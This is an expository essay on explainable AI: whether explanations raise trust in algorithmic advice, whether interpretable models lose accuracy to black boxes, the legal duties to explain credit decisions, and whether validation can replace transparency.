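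Ahn and colleagues found that explanations did not robustly improve trust, while outcome feedback had a significantly greater and more reliable effect. An earlier version, *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (2021), reports these effects as ranges. At the midpoints of those ranges, feedback raised the weight on advice by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. The four estimates for the two kinds of explanation lay between 0.09 and 0.15, and only one was statistically significant.

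All four estimates were positive, however, which is more consistent with a small effect of explanations than with none. In the earlier version, both kinds of explanation increased trust when the researchers combined the two experiments. The weight on advice becomes erratic when someone's first answer is already close to the AI's, so the researchers left out cases where the two were closer than 0.15, a wider margin than the 0.05 they had registered in advance. They did not rely on the combined result because it did not hold for every choice of margin.

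Feedback and explanations each had only modest effects on the accuracy of people's final estimates. Neither reinforced or replaced the other.

With feedback, people's trust in the AI generally grew from one couple to the next. But if someone had moved towards the AI's estimate and become less accurate as a result, they gave its advice less weight on the next couple. This drop resembles the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found, although here feedback increased trust overall. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, calls distrust after a single failure irrational, because no AI is perfect.

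The same article gives an example of too much trust. A user estimates a probability of 25 per cent, sees that the AI's estimate is 50 per cent, and moves to 75:

- Weight on advice = (75 − 25) ÷ (50 − 25) = 2

By this measure, the user trusts the AI twice as much as someone who accepts its estimate, which gives a weight of 1. Yet the user ends 25 points away from the AI, as far as at the start. A high average weight can therefore come partly from people who overshot the advice.

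Outcome feedback also requires the outcome to arrive in time. Ahn and colleagues note that it may not when the prediction is someone's risk of developing a disease. The same is true of loans, where an explanation may be available years before the outcome.

### When explanations invite second-guessing

In the experiments on tweets, dates and job applicants, people could use some knowledge of their own in each case. Business decisions often involve so much chance that a good decision can look bad afterwards. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) studied such decisions in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. Participants ran an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order before knowing the demand. Demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves in some groups and between 50 and 950 in others, but participants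 did not know these ranges.

For 30 of the 48 rounds, three of them for practice, most participants had help from an algorithm. They first chose an order, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and either kept their own number or switched. The analysis covers 609 people, some of them in a control group without the algorithm. Only 52 made more profit than the algorithm. On average, participants would have earned about 10 per cent more by always following it.

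The groups that had the algorithm differed in what else they saw. One group received only general information about AI, which left the algorithm a black box. A second read why the designers had built the algorithm as they had and what it could do. A third saw how it worked through a decision tree that led step by step to the recommendation. A fourth received both explanations. A fifth received neither, but could compare the algorithm's running profit with their own.

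| Information about the algorithm | Rounds in which people followed it | Trust at the end (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None (black box) | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Why it was designed that way | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How it works | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both explanations | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Its profit beside the user's own | 48.2% | 4.84 |

People who received both explanations followed the algorithm significantly less often than people with the black box. Those who learned only how it worked also followed it less often, but that difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.074). Learning the reasons for the design had no clear effect, so the explanation of how the algorithm worked was apparently what put people off.

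Altintas and colleagues call the cause computational overconfidence. Participants who saw the steps could work out the recommendation themselves, and this led them to believe, wrongly, that they could do better. The researchers base this account on participants' written comments and did not measure overconfidence directly. The steps may instead have made the algorithm look too simple to be worth following, or people may have found fault with a rule that changed its order after each day's sales. The group with both explanations also had the most to read.

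*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) reports an earlier experiment in which people who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but the researchers did not find that they followed it more closely. They were also worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. So being able to predict a model's output need not make people more willing to accept it. This agrees with the bread-shop result, although it is no evidence that people think they can outperform the model.

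A field study at a large fashion company found a similar reluctance among professionals. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied how an algorithm's interpretability affected acceptance of its recommendations. According to Altintas and colleagues, the company was replacing a weighted average of past figures, which employees could understand, with a neural network, which they could not, and employees used the network's recommendations more. In interviews, managers described using what they knew of the older model to confirm opinions they already held. The two systems' recommendations may also have differed in quality, so clarity is not the only possible cause.

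The table also shows that people's use of the algorithm did not always match their reported trust in it. People who received both explanations used the algorithm least but reported slightly more trust in it than people with the black box. The mismatch was larger between the two levels of uncertainty. People followed the algorithm more often when demand varied a great deal than when it was steady (48.3 against 37.5 per cent of rounds), but rated their trust in it lower (3.82 against 4.82). The researchers suggest that people facing erratic demand doubted their own judgement even more than the algorithm's. They cite *It's Complicated* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022), a larger follow-up to the tweet experiment, as earlier evidence that measures of use and self-reported trust can give different results.

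When users saw the algorithm's profit beside their own, they trusted the algorithm more at both levels of uncertainty and did not use it less. The figures also let them compare the model's record with their own, which Yin and colleagues suspect people do anyway. Lee and See expected trust to be more stable when it rests on more than one of a system's performance, process and purpose. In the bread shop experiment, people who learned about both purpose and process followed the algorithm least. But no group received both a full explanation and the profit figures, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations would support trust that already rests on a good record.

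### What people say they want

Explanations look more valuable when researchers ask people for their opinions. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 non-experts. Participants wanted AI to be interpretable across various real applications and at different levels of accuracy and autonomy. They considered interpretability more important when the stakes were high and when the AI was distributing something scarce. Deciding who receives a donated kidney, for example, meets both conditions.

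High stakes and scarce resources had made participants value interpretability, but under the same conditions they put accuracy first when interpretability came at its expense. These findings are compatible, because people may want more of every good property in a system when its decisions matter more, and still care most that the decisions are right. Asking people only whether explanations are important will reveal strong support for them, but not what people would give up to have them.

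Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, asked two citizens' juries in the UK to weigh accuracy against explainability. A citizens' jury brings together a cross-section of the public to hear evidence and deliberate before voting on a policy question. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. The jurors considered three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability, and voted for the one they preferred in each of four situations. Two of the situations were in health care (diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients), and the others were selecting job applicants and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

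The jurors favoured accuracy over explainability in health care. In the other two situations, they valued explainability as much as accuracy or more. High stakes alone cannot explain the difference, because a decision about an offender's future is also serious. The jurors' reasons are more helpful. Their reasons for favouring accuracy included how decisions affect individuals and society, and more efficient services. Their reasons for favouring explainability included that people could learn from a decision and improve their prospects, and that humans could find and correct bias in the system.

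These reasons suggest that it matters what a person can do with an explanation. Someone having a stroke needs the right treatment quickly and can do little with an explanation of how the system recognised the stroke. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to prepare a better application or challenge an unfair decision. Similarly, a loan applicant who learns that missed payments led to the refusal knows what to change.

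The juries had only 36 members in total, so the results do not give reliable proportions for the British public. But the jurors had days to consider the question, rather than the minutes a survey may allow. Both methods also presented the choice between accuracy and explanation as a given, and neither asked people to rely on a system and bear the consequences.

### Why people want explanations but do not act on them

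Accuracy matters a great deal in both the surveys and the experiments. The findings on explanations appear to conflict, since people say they value explanations, but in most of the experiments explanations did little to raise trust. This is partly because the two kinds of research put people in different positions. The juries thought about fairness and the people a decision affects, while participants in the experiments used the model themselves to label a tweet or order the bread. A rejected loan applicant may have good reason to demand an explanation that would not help the loan officer decide whether the score is right.

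People may also want an explanation to be available without intending to read it each time. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an online study of decision support in which many participants spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail. The researchers had not expected this, and then explored what makes people look more carefully. An explanation can reveal an error only to someone who examines it. Hunsicker and colleagues' participants, for example, would have had to compare five bars with each applicant's CV to see that the charts were wrong.

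An explanation that nobody examines can still affect behaviour. Papenmeier and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz in which people complied with a request more often when it came with a reason, and an empty reason was nearly as persuasive as a real one. When complying was more inconvenient, people paid attention, and an informative reason worked better than an empty one. Similarly, a hurried user may follow a model because it has offered a reason, without weighing that reason or trusting the model more. This could explain why highlights in the tweet experiment were associated with lower reported trust but a greater tendency to follow the model when it was wrong. However, people followed faithful highlights more than random ones, so they cannot have ignored the content completely.

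A reader who examines an explanation closely may find that the model relies on words no person would choose, as in the tweet experiment, or on a rule that looks easy to improve, as in the bread shop. Papenmeier and colleagues mention a study by Cramer and colleagues of a system that recommended art. People who felt they understood the system trusted it more, but the study found no evidence that making the system transparent directly increased trust. Cramer and colleagues suspected that transparency also shows users the system's limits, which cancels out the benefit.

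Someone who asks for an explanation may reasonably hope to find such limits. Suppose a loan officer reads that a credit score depends mainly on length of employment, and sets the score aside for an applicant just back from raising children. The officer has used the explanation well, but in an experiment that measures only how often people follow the model, that decision would count as a loss of trust. In the bread shop, nearly everyone did worse than the algorithm, so most refusals to follow it were probably mistakes. In lending, whether the officer was right to refuse would depend on how well the model predicts repayment for people returning to work.

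## Whether designers must give up accuracy to gain explainability

A loan officer works with whatever model the lender provides, but the designer of that model can choose how complex to make it. Many designers believe that a more explainable model will be less accurate. One version of this belief has to be true. Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best interpretable model for a problem can at most equal the best model of any kind:

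- Accuracy gap = accuracy of the best model − accuracy of the best interpretable model ≥ 0

The trade-off claim is that the gap is usually large enough to matter, so designers must give up accuracy to make a model easier to understand. The inequality doesn't establish this, because it allows the gap to be zero. The inequality also applies only to the best possible models, which developers rarely find. With limited data, a complex model can fit chance patterns in its training data that do not recur, so a simpler one may be more accurate in use.

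### From Breiman to DARPA

The statistician Breiman (2001) wrote in *Statistical Modeling* that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. His main evidence was a comparison of single decision trees with random forests, in which many trees, each grown with some randomness, vote on the answer. On breast cancer data, the forest's error rate was 2.9 per cent and the single tree's was 5.9 per cent. On a letter-recognition task the rates were 3.4 and 12.4 per cent, but on diabetes data they were nearly equal, 24.2 and 25.3 per cent. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because it is so hard to trace how a hundred trees arrived at their vote.

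Breiman thought a model's purpose was to provide accurate information about how outcomes depend on inputs. He advised designers to pursue accuracy first and then try to work out why the model succeeds, rather than balance accuracy against explainability.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on explainable AI in 2017. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe what seems to be "an inherent tension" between performance and explainability. They illustrate this with a graph, which they call notional, that places deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the explainable but inaccurate end. The programme aimed to avoid the trade-off by making models more explainable while keeping their performance high.

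Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She objects that no data went into DARPA's graph and that its axes have no units. She also doubts that anyone could draw it fairly, because comparing CART, a decision-tree method from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 would not show that interpretable models are less accurate. Breiman's single trees also came from CART, so his comparison is better evidence that CART is weak than that interpretable models in general are.

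Rudin's own claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of applicants' incomes and missed payments. She argues that complex classifiers often do no better on such data than much simpler ones, once someone has prepared the data well. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict equally well.

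People also make more typing errors on long forms. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. A complex model can therefore be less accurate in a courthouse than it was in the developer's tests.

Rudin also worked on a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid. She reports that the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, but that being able to interpret the results helped the team find faults in the data and false assumptions about it. She says correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A black box could presumably have used the corrected data too, but the team might not have found the faults with only a black box.

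### Many models with about the same accuracy

Rudin also argues that if many different models predict about equally well on a dataset, at least one of them is likely to be interpretable. Breiman had named this multiplicity of models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses tell different stories about the same events. He observed that among the roughly 140,000 linear formulas that use five variables out of 30, many generally come within 1 per cent of the lowest error. When he removed a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training data and grew a new decision tree, he could get a very different tree with almost the same accuracy.

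The argument makes it more likely that an accurate interpretable model exists, but does not prove it. It is most plausible where chance limits how accurate any model can be, as with loan defaults, because a simple model may then reach the same limit as a complex one. On other problems, all the most accurate models may be complex. Rudin and her co-authors later wrote in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that simple yet accurate models exist for many real datasets, but this does not establish how many datasets lack such models.

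Breiman also saw a problem in the same effect, because equally accurate formulas that use different variables give different accounts of what matters. A lender might refuse an applicant for missed payments under one credit formula and for a short time in their current job under another. Each explanation would accurately describe how its formula reached the decision, but the reason the applicant hears depends on which formula the designer happened to pick.

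### Recent comparisons on tables of data

A fair test of the trade-off needs strong interpretable models as well as strong black boxes. Among the strongest are generalised additive models, which work out the effect of each input separately and add the effects up:

- Score = baseline + f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(years in job) + …

A designer can plot each function as a curve, and an officer can read from the curves how much each fact added to an applicant's score. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern model of this type that can also include the joint effects of some pairs of inputs.

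*TabArena* (2025) compares EBMs and linear models with black boxes on many datasets. It uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other on a dataset:

- Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

On this benchmark, a lead of 400 points means a 91 per cent chance of winning (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026). The table shows single models whose settings the researchers tuned. The last column gives the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset had a lower error than the model in that row.

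| Model | Type | Elo rating | Error reduction with the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Black box (boosted trees) | 1,475 | 7.8% |
| TabM | Black box (neural network) | 1,455 | 7.7% |
| LightGBM | Black box (boosted trees) | 1,450 | 9.0% |
| EBM | Interpretable | 1,236 | 15.0% |
| Linear model | Interpretable | 882 | 31.4% |

On these ratings, CatBoost has an 80 per cent chance of beating the EBM, which supports the trade-off claim. But the EBM has an 88 per cent chance of beating the linear model, so the choice between interpretable models matters at least as much as the choice between an EBM and a black box. Without tuning, the EBM has a rating of 1,202, and the benchmark sets an untuned random forest at 1,000. The untuned EBM, an interpretable model, therefore has about a 76 per cent chance of beating an untuned random forest, the kind of model to which Breiman gave an A+ for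 prediction.

Elo ratings measure how often a model wins, but not by how much. As a rough illustration, suppose the averages in the last column applied to error rates, and the best method for a lender's data was wrong on 6 per cent of loans. CatBoost would then be wrong on about 6.5 per cent and the EBM on about 7.1 per cent. That difference would matter to a lender with a million customers, but a loan officer who sees forty files a day might never notice it.

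The best black boxes have improved since then. Tabular foundation models are large networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions on a new one. On the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), which covers 99 methods and 51 datasets, the leading model has a rating of 1,957 and wins 94.6 per cent of its comparisons. The accuracy gap has therefore probably grown. Researchers are also trying to make such models interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a tabular foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model.

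Averages hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores on seven datasets, using a measure that balances precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. On three datasets, logistic regression, a simple linear method, came within 0.04 of the best black box. On three others, it scored about half as much as the best black box, or less. On one of these, where logistic regression scored 0.358 and the best black box 0.974, a decision tree scored 0.932. A designer who had tried only logistic regression would have concluded that interpretability required a large loss of accuracy.

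The paper's own model, also called XNNTab, was at most 0.02 behind the best black box on six of the seven datasets and 0.064 behind on the other. These results come from the model's developers. XNNTab is a neural network whose internal features they try to make readable, so it is less obviously interpretable than a formula or a tree.

How much accuracy an explainable model loses depends partly on interactions between inputs. Additive models, which sum a separate curve for each input, cannot represent a case where a high income makes missed payments harmless only for older applicants with secure jobs. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), these models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs in combination, but remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets.

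Designers cannot easily tell in advance which interpretable model will do well. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula, usually did best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, such as repaid and defaulted loans, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best. The designer of a credit model would therefore have to try several, and in the study, methods that aim for very small models took much longer to train.

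Billa and colleagues did not set out to compare these methods with black boxes, but they cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues, mainly of additive models, that found strong evidence against the trade-off. The datasets and black boxes used in that study may explain why its results differ from those of *TabArena*. For tabular data, Rudin is right that the trade-off does not always hold. A well-chosen interpretable model often loses little accuracy, although a designer who wants the highest accuracy will still usually end up choosing a black box.

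### Why images and language differ

Someone has to describe a loan applicant in meaningful quantities before a model can process the application, whereas a photograph arrives as thousands of brightness values, each of which reveals almost nothing about what the picture shows. *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) compared five types of model on two medical tasks. One was detecting heart disease from a table of 13 facts about each of 303 patients, and the other was detecting tumours in brain scans of 50,176 pixels each (224 by 224). Medical students also rated how well each model explained its predictions, from 1 to 7.

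| Model | Accuracy, heart records | Accuracy, brain scans | Median rating, heart records | Median rating, brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 44.5% | 4 | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 58.0% | 6 | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82.3% | 65.7% | 3.5 | 3 |
| Random forest | 77.5% | 66.0% | 5 | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84.4% | 89.5% | 2 | 2 |

On the heart records, the network was only two points ahead of the next model, a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the two classes. On the scans, its lead was more than 23 points. A tumour can appear anywhere and in many shapes, so a model has to combine pixels into edges and outlines before it can recognise one. Deep networks learn to do this, unlike the other models. Simple models are also no easier to explain on scans, because a doctor learns nothing from knowing that pixel 30,000 has a weight of 0.2.

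The linear model was a poor benchmark, however. A program that always answered "no tumour" would have been right on 55 per cent of the scans, well above the linear model's 44.5 per cent.

Language presents a similar problem, since the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A model that adds up a weight for each word cannot identify "not bad" as praise unless its designer adds the phrase as a separate feature. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into the networks without losing accuracy. A network could, for example, classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures. The user can then see which comparisons mattered, though not how the network calculated the similarity between two parts.

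### Whether people understand simple models better

The trade-off claim also depends on people finding simple models easier to understand. The students' ratings in Herm and colleagues' experiment only partly support this. The students rated the network lowest on both tasks, as expected. But they rated linear regression, a standard example of an interpretable model, below the random forest, which Breiman had given an F for interpretability. The students did not see all the trees in the forest, which probably made it look simpler than it was.

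In a second experiment, Herm and colleagues added post-hoc explanations to the network that read brain scans. The 98 participants gave the network a median rating of 2 with no explanation, and 6 when they saw either the area of the scan that had led to the prediction or similar scans with their predictions. The decision tree's highest rating was also 6. But they rated how good an explanation seemed, and the experiment did not test whether anyone understood the model or worked better with it, so the bogus justifications in the Eurovision experiment might have earned good ratings too.

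Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) did test understanding in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They gave 168 people who worked in education models that predicted which pupils would fail, and 168 who worked in property models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each person used one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest. Some saw the black box with SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. All participants had to predict each model's output for a new case and identify the feature that most affected its predictions overall.

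The difference between interpretable models and black boxes was not statistically significant in either task. In the education study, people were best at predicting the output of the black box without SHAP, which came with the least information. Participants also rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Those who saw the decision tree did worst at naming the most important feature. They often chose the one at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch, although the instructions had identified the features that mattered most.

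Everyone, including people with the black box, had received that overview of the important features, so the experiment did not compare a transparent model with a completely opaque one. Each participant attempted each task only once per model, and with so few answers, a real difference could fail to reach significance. Some people also misunderstood the second task and named the feature that mattered most for the single case in front of them. Still, the results count against the assumption that showing people the whole model will help them understand what it does. Bell and colleagues compare understanding a model without seeing its inner workings to operating a television without knowing how it produces a picture.

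They found little trade-off in overall accuracy either. In both studies, the best black box was right on 89 per cent of cases and the best interpretable model on 88 per cent. But a tax office might have time to inspect only the quarter of houses that the model ranks highest. In that quarter, the best black box was right on 85 per cent of the houses it flagged, and the best interpretable model on 78 per cent. The size of the trade-off therefore depends on what the designer measures.

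### A harmless-looking marker and a dangerous rule

Some critics think designers should not give up even a little accuracy for explainability. One critic's thought experiment involves a program that looks for cancerous cells in microscope images. The program can use two clusters of proteins. Cluster A identifies cancer with an AUC of 0.99, meaning a 99% chance of ranking a random cancerous cell above a random healthy one. Cluster B has an AUC of 0.989. The two appear together in almost every cancerous cell, but B looks dark and ugly, while A looks harmless even to an expert. The program gives A slightly more weight, and a doctor who sees this objects that B should count for more.

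Changing the weights to satisfy the doctor would make the program slightly worse, and some patients would suffer just so that it made a better impression. The critic argues that anyone who rejects this change should also reject explainability in general, because developers could have spent the same time and computing power on accuracy. Nobody knows how much that would improve accuracy until someone tries it.

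One reply is that the program is already explainable. Its designer can show that it relies on A and that A predicts cancer, and the doctor merely dislikes the explanation. The example also works only if A's small advantage is real and continues in use. A designer can judge this only from test results, which can be better for a rule that would kill people.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes such a rule. In the 1990s, researchers trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another model, made of readable rules, had learned from the same records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

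The pattern was real, because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Treating them at home on a model's recommendation would have removed the care that had kept them alive. Test accuracy could not reveal the danger, because the test patients had received the same intensive care and the rule predicted their survival correctly. The researchers could not tell what else the network had learned, so they gave up its extra accuracy and chose logistic regression for use with patients.

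Caruana and colleagues later fitted additive models that included terms for some pairs of inputs, the method behind the EBM, to pneumonia records. The models were about as accurate as the black boxes the team tried, and they showed the effect of asthma as a separate term that doctors could question and remove. Designers therefore no longer had to give up accuracy to get a model that people could correct.

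The asthma rule and cluster A look alike to a developer because both improve the test score and both seem wrong to a doctor. But the pneumonia doctors could explain why the pattern would fail once the model began to influence treatment, while the cancer doctor can say only that A looks harmless. Inspecting a model is worth the effort when it leads someone to ask why a pattern holds, though answering that question still takes knowledge from outside the model. More testing might also have exposed the asthma rule, but only if someone had tested what happens when asthma patients stay at home.

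### How many errors users must catch

The asthma rule was an error that designers could correct once, before anyone used the model. An interpretable model might also help its users catch errors in single cases. Suppose a lender has to choose between two models for predicting whether applicants will repay. The black box is right on 94 per cent of cases, and officers always follow it. The interpretable model is right on 92 per cent, but officers can inspect its reasoning and overrule it. They catch a share c of its errors and wrongly reject a share r of its correct answers. Since there are only two possible answers, overruling a wrong one always gives the right one:

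- Accuracy with the interpretable model = 0.92 × (1 − r) + 0.08 × c

This is higher than 0.94 only if

- 0.08c − 0.92r > 0.02

If officers never reject a correct answer, they need to catch more than 25 per cent of the errors. That threshold rises quickly if they reject some correct answers, because the model gives more than eleven correct answers for every wrong one.

| Share of correct answers rejected (r) | Correct answers lost per 1,000 cases | Share of errors officers must catch (c) |
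|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | More than 25% |
| 1% | 9.2 | More than 36.5% |
| 2% | 18.4 | More than 48% |
| 5% | 46 | More than 82.5% |

If officers reject more than about 6.5 per cent of the correct answers, the interpretable model does worse even if they catch every error. Officers therefore have to catch errors without rejecting many correct answers. At the threshold for rejecting 2 per cent of correct answers (r = 2%), they overrule the model about 57 times in 1,000 cases and have to be right about 38 of those times.

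The thresholds depend heavily on the accuracy gap. If the interpretable model is right on 93.5 per cent of cases and officers reject no correct answers, they need to catch only about 8 per cent of its errors. A well-chosen EBM can therefore be a much better prospect than a linear formula. The calculation also favours the interpretable model by assuming that officers never catch the black box's errors. If they caught 10 per cent of those errors without rejecting any correct answers, the black box's total would rise to 94.6 per cent, and c would have to exceed 32.5 per cent even with r at zero.

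A lender would also have to consider what each error costs, since a default may lose far more money than a refused customer would have brought in. Where a case has more than two possible answers, an officer who spots a mistake may still replace it with another. The decision then depends on whether explanations raise c without also raising r, which only an experiment with real users can show.

### Contesting a decision

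Explanations have uses besides building trust, as the citizens' juries recognised. Bell and colleagues list several, including appealing against a refused loan, finding unfairness, debugging a model and auditing it. Rudin adds that a judge who can see how a risk score works can also see what is missing from it. The COMPAS score does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges do not know this.

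An unfaithful explanation can lead people to challenge the wrong part of a model. Rudin argues that this happened when ProPublica journalists accused COMPAS of racial bias after approximating its predictions with a linear model that used race. She says COMPAS may never have used race itself, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could have produced the same pattern. The outcomes might still be unfair to Black defendants, but a defendant who contested the use of race might be challenging something the program doesn't do. An interpretable model would let the defendant check whether it used race.

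Lenders in the European Union have a legal duty to explain some automated decisions. When a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects a person, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved, and generally allows them to request human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so lenders do not necessarily avoid these duties by having an officer make the final decision.

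A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn, in terms an ordinary person could understand, which personal data the assessment had used and how. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but the company could explain how different data would have changed the result.

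Billa and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act and the GDPR as reasons for growing demand for interpretable models. The Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. It gives people harmed by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements, even if a person made the decision based on the system's output. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, so for now lenders' obligations come mostly from the GDPR.

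Neither law requires lenders to use an interpretable model. A lender could meet the court's standard with a black box by running it on altered copies of an applicant's data and reporting a change that would have led to approval, such as two fewer missed payments. The report would be true of the model because the lender had tested that change. But it would describe only one way to get a different answer, and an applicant who suspects that the model penalised a career break would need the lender to test that as well.

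## Validation in place of understanding

A lender that keeps its black box can still test it. Several writers on medical AI argue that enough testing can take the place of understanding, because people already depend on many things they do not understand. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are right to rely on drugs, vaccines and physics that they do not understand.
2. They are right to do so because other people have tested these things.
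3. Testers can examine a black-box model in the same way.
4. A well-tested black box can therefore deserve the same trust.

### What the examples support

Physics is the weakest example, because a critic can reply that a radiotherapy patient is right to rely on nuclear physics only because physicists understand it. Nobody understands a deep neural network in that way. Some drugs are better examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases, doctors had to rely on evidence that the drug worked.

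In other cases, doctors had an explanation, but it was wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved them wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more people developed cancer and died in this group than in the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually have a theory of why they should work.

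The argument is weaker in fields with better theories. A structural engineer can calculate the load a bridge will bear before anyone builds it, and can explain which features of the design matter. An engineer who could only report that similar bridges had stayed up would be giving a worse reason to trust the bridge than engineers can normally give. Lending is closer to medicine, since no theory predicts which borrower will lose a job.

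### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of the argument called computational reliabilism. Suppose a program calculates chemotherapy doses. Doctors are justified in believing its results if the program is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They do not need to follow its calculations, but they do need evidence that it is reliable. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds:

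- verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and with data from experiments
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or only a simplification made in building it
- the history of the program's successes and failures in use
- the judgement of experts in the field

They also argue that a post-hoc explanation cannot make a black box trustworthy. A heat map comes from a second program, and the doctor needs a reason to believe that this program describes the first one correctly. If the second program is opaque too, the doctor has the same problem trusting it. This objection does not apply to an interpretable model, which needs no second program. A developer can test an explanation's fidelity, but then the doctor's trust in the explanation also rests on testing.

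Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent about transparency. They write that it is not always necessary, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers*, they report that the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency were a common worry among their critics.

Their claim is also only about whether to believe a result. Suppose a reliable algorithm reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction and say they were putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability is necessary for acting on a result but does not settle what to do.

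In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar view based on the failures of explanation methods. They argue that current methods can mislead people making decisions about individual patients, and that rigorous validation more directly achieves what people hope to gain from explanations. They caution against requiring clinical AI to be explainable.

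Shen (2022) makes the strongest claim in *Trust in AI*: being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for judging whether to trust it, and interpretability is neither. Like Jacovi and colleagues, Shen starts from a contract that says what the user expects of the model. The user's task is to estimate a probability:

- Trustworthiness = P(the model fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

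Someone who can run the model on any data and any task can collect whatever evidence the contract calls for, so this access is sufficient in principle. Shen argues that it is also necessary, because reading a complex program cannot replace running it. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned users that he had proved a piece of code correct but never tried it.

Shen's proof of sufficiency assumes that the tester can obtain the right cases. A loan officer can run a credit model on any application, but cannot find out today whether next year's applicants will repay. Shen accepts that testing can take enormous effort and that interpretability sometimes saves data. In one of his examples, researchers found that an image classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, so they could predict that it would make mistakes on pictures of spoons without sauce before collecting any.

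### The case for transparency

Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, accepts that testing can show a model to be reliable but denies that this is enough for trust. He describes an investor who has told his broker that he is strongly committed to fighting climate change. The broker puts his money into coal and earns a good return. The investor can reasonably feel betrayed, because trust requires good reason to believe that the other party is competent and will also act on one's behalf. According to von Eschenbach, nobody can judge this without some insight into how and why the other party acts.

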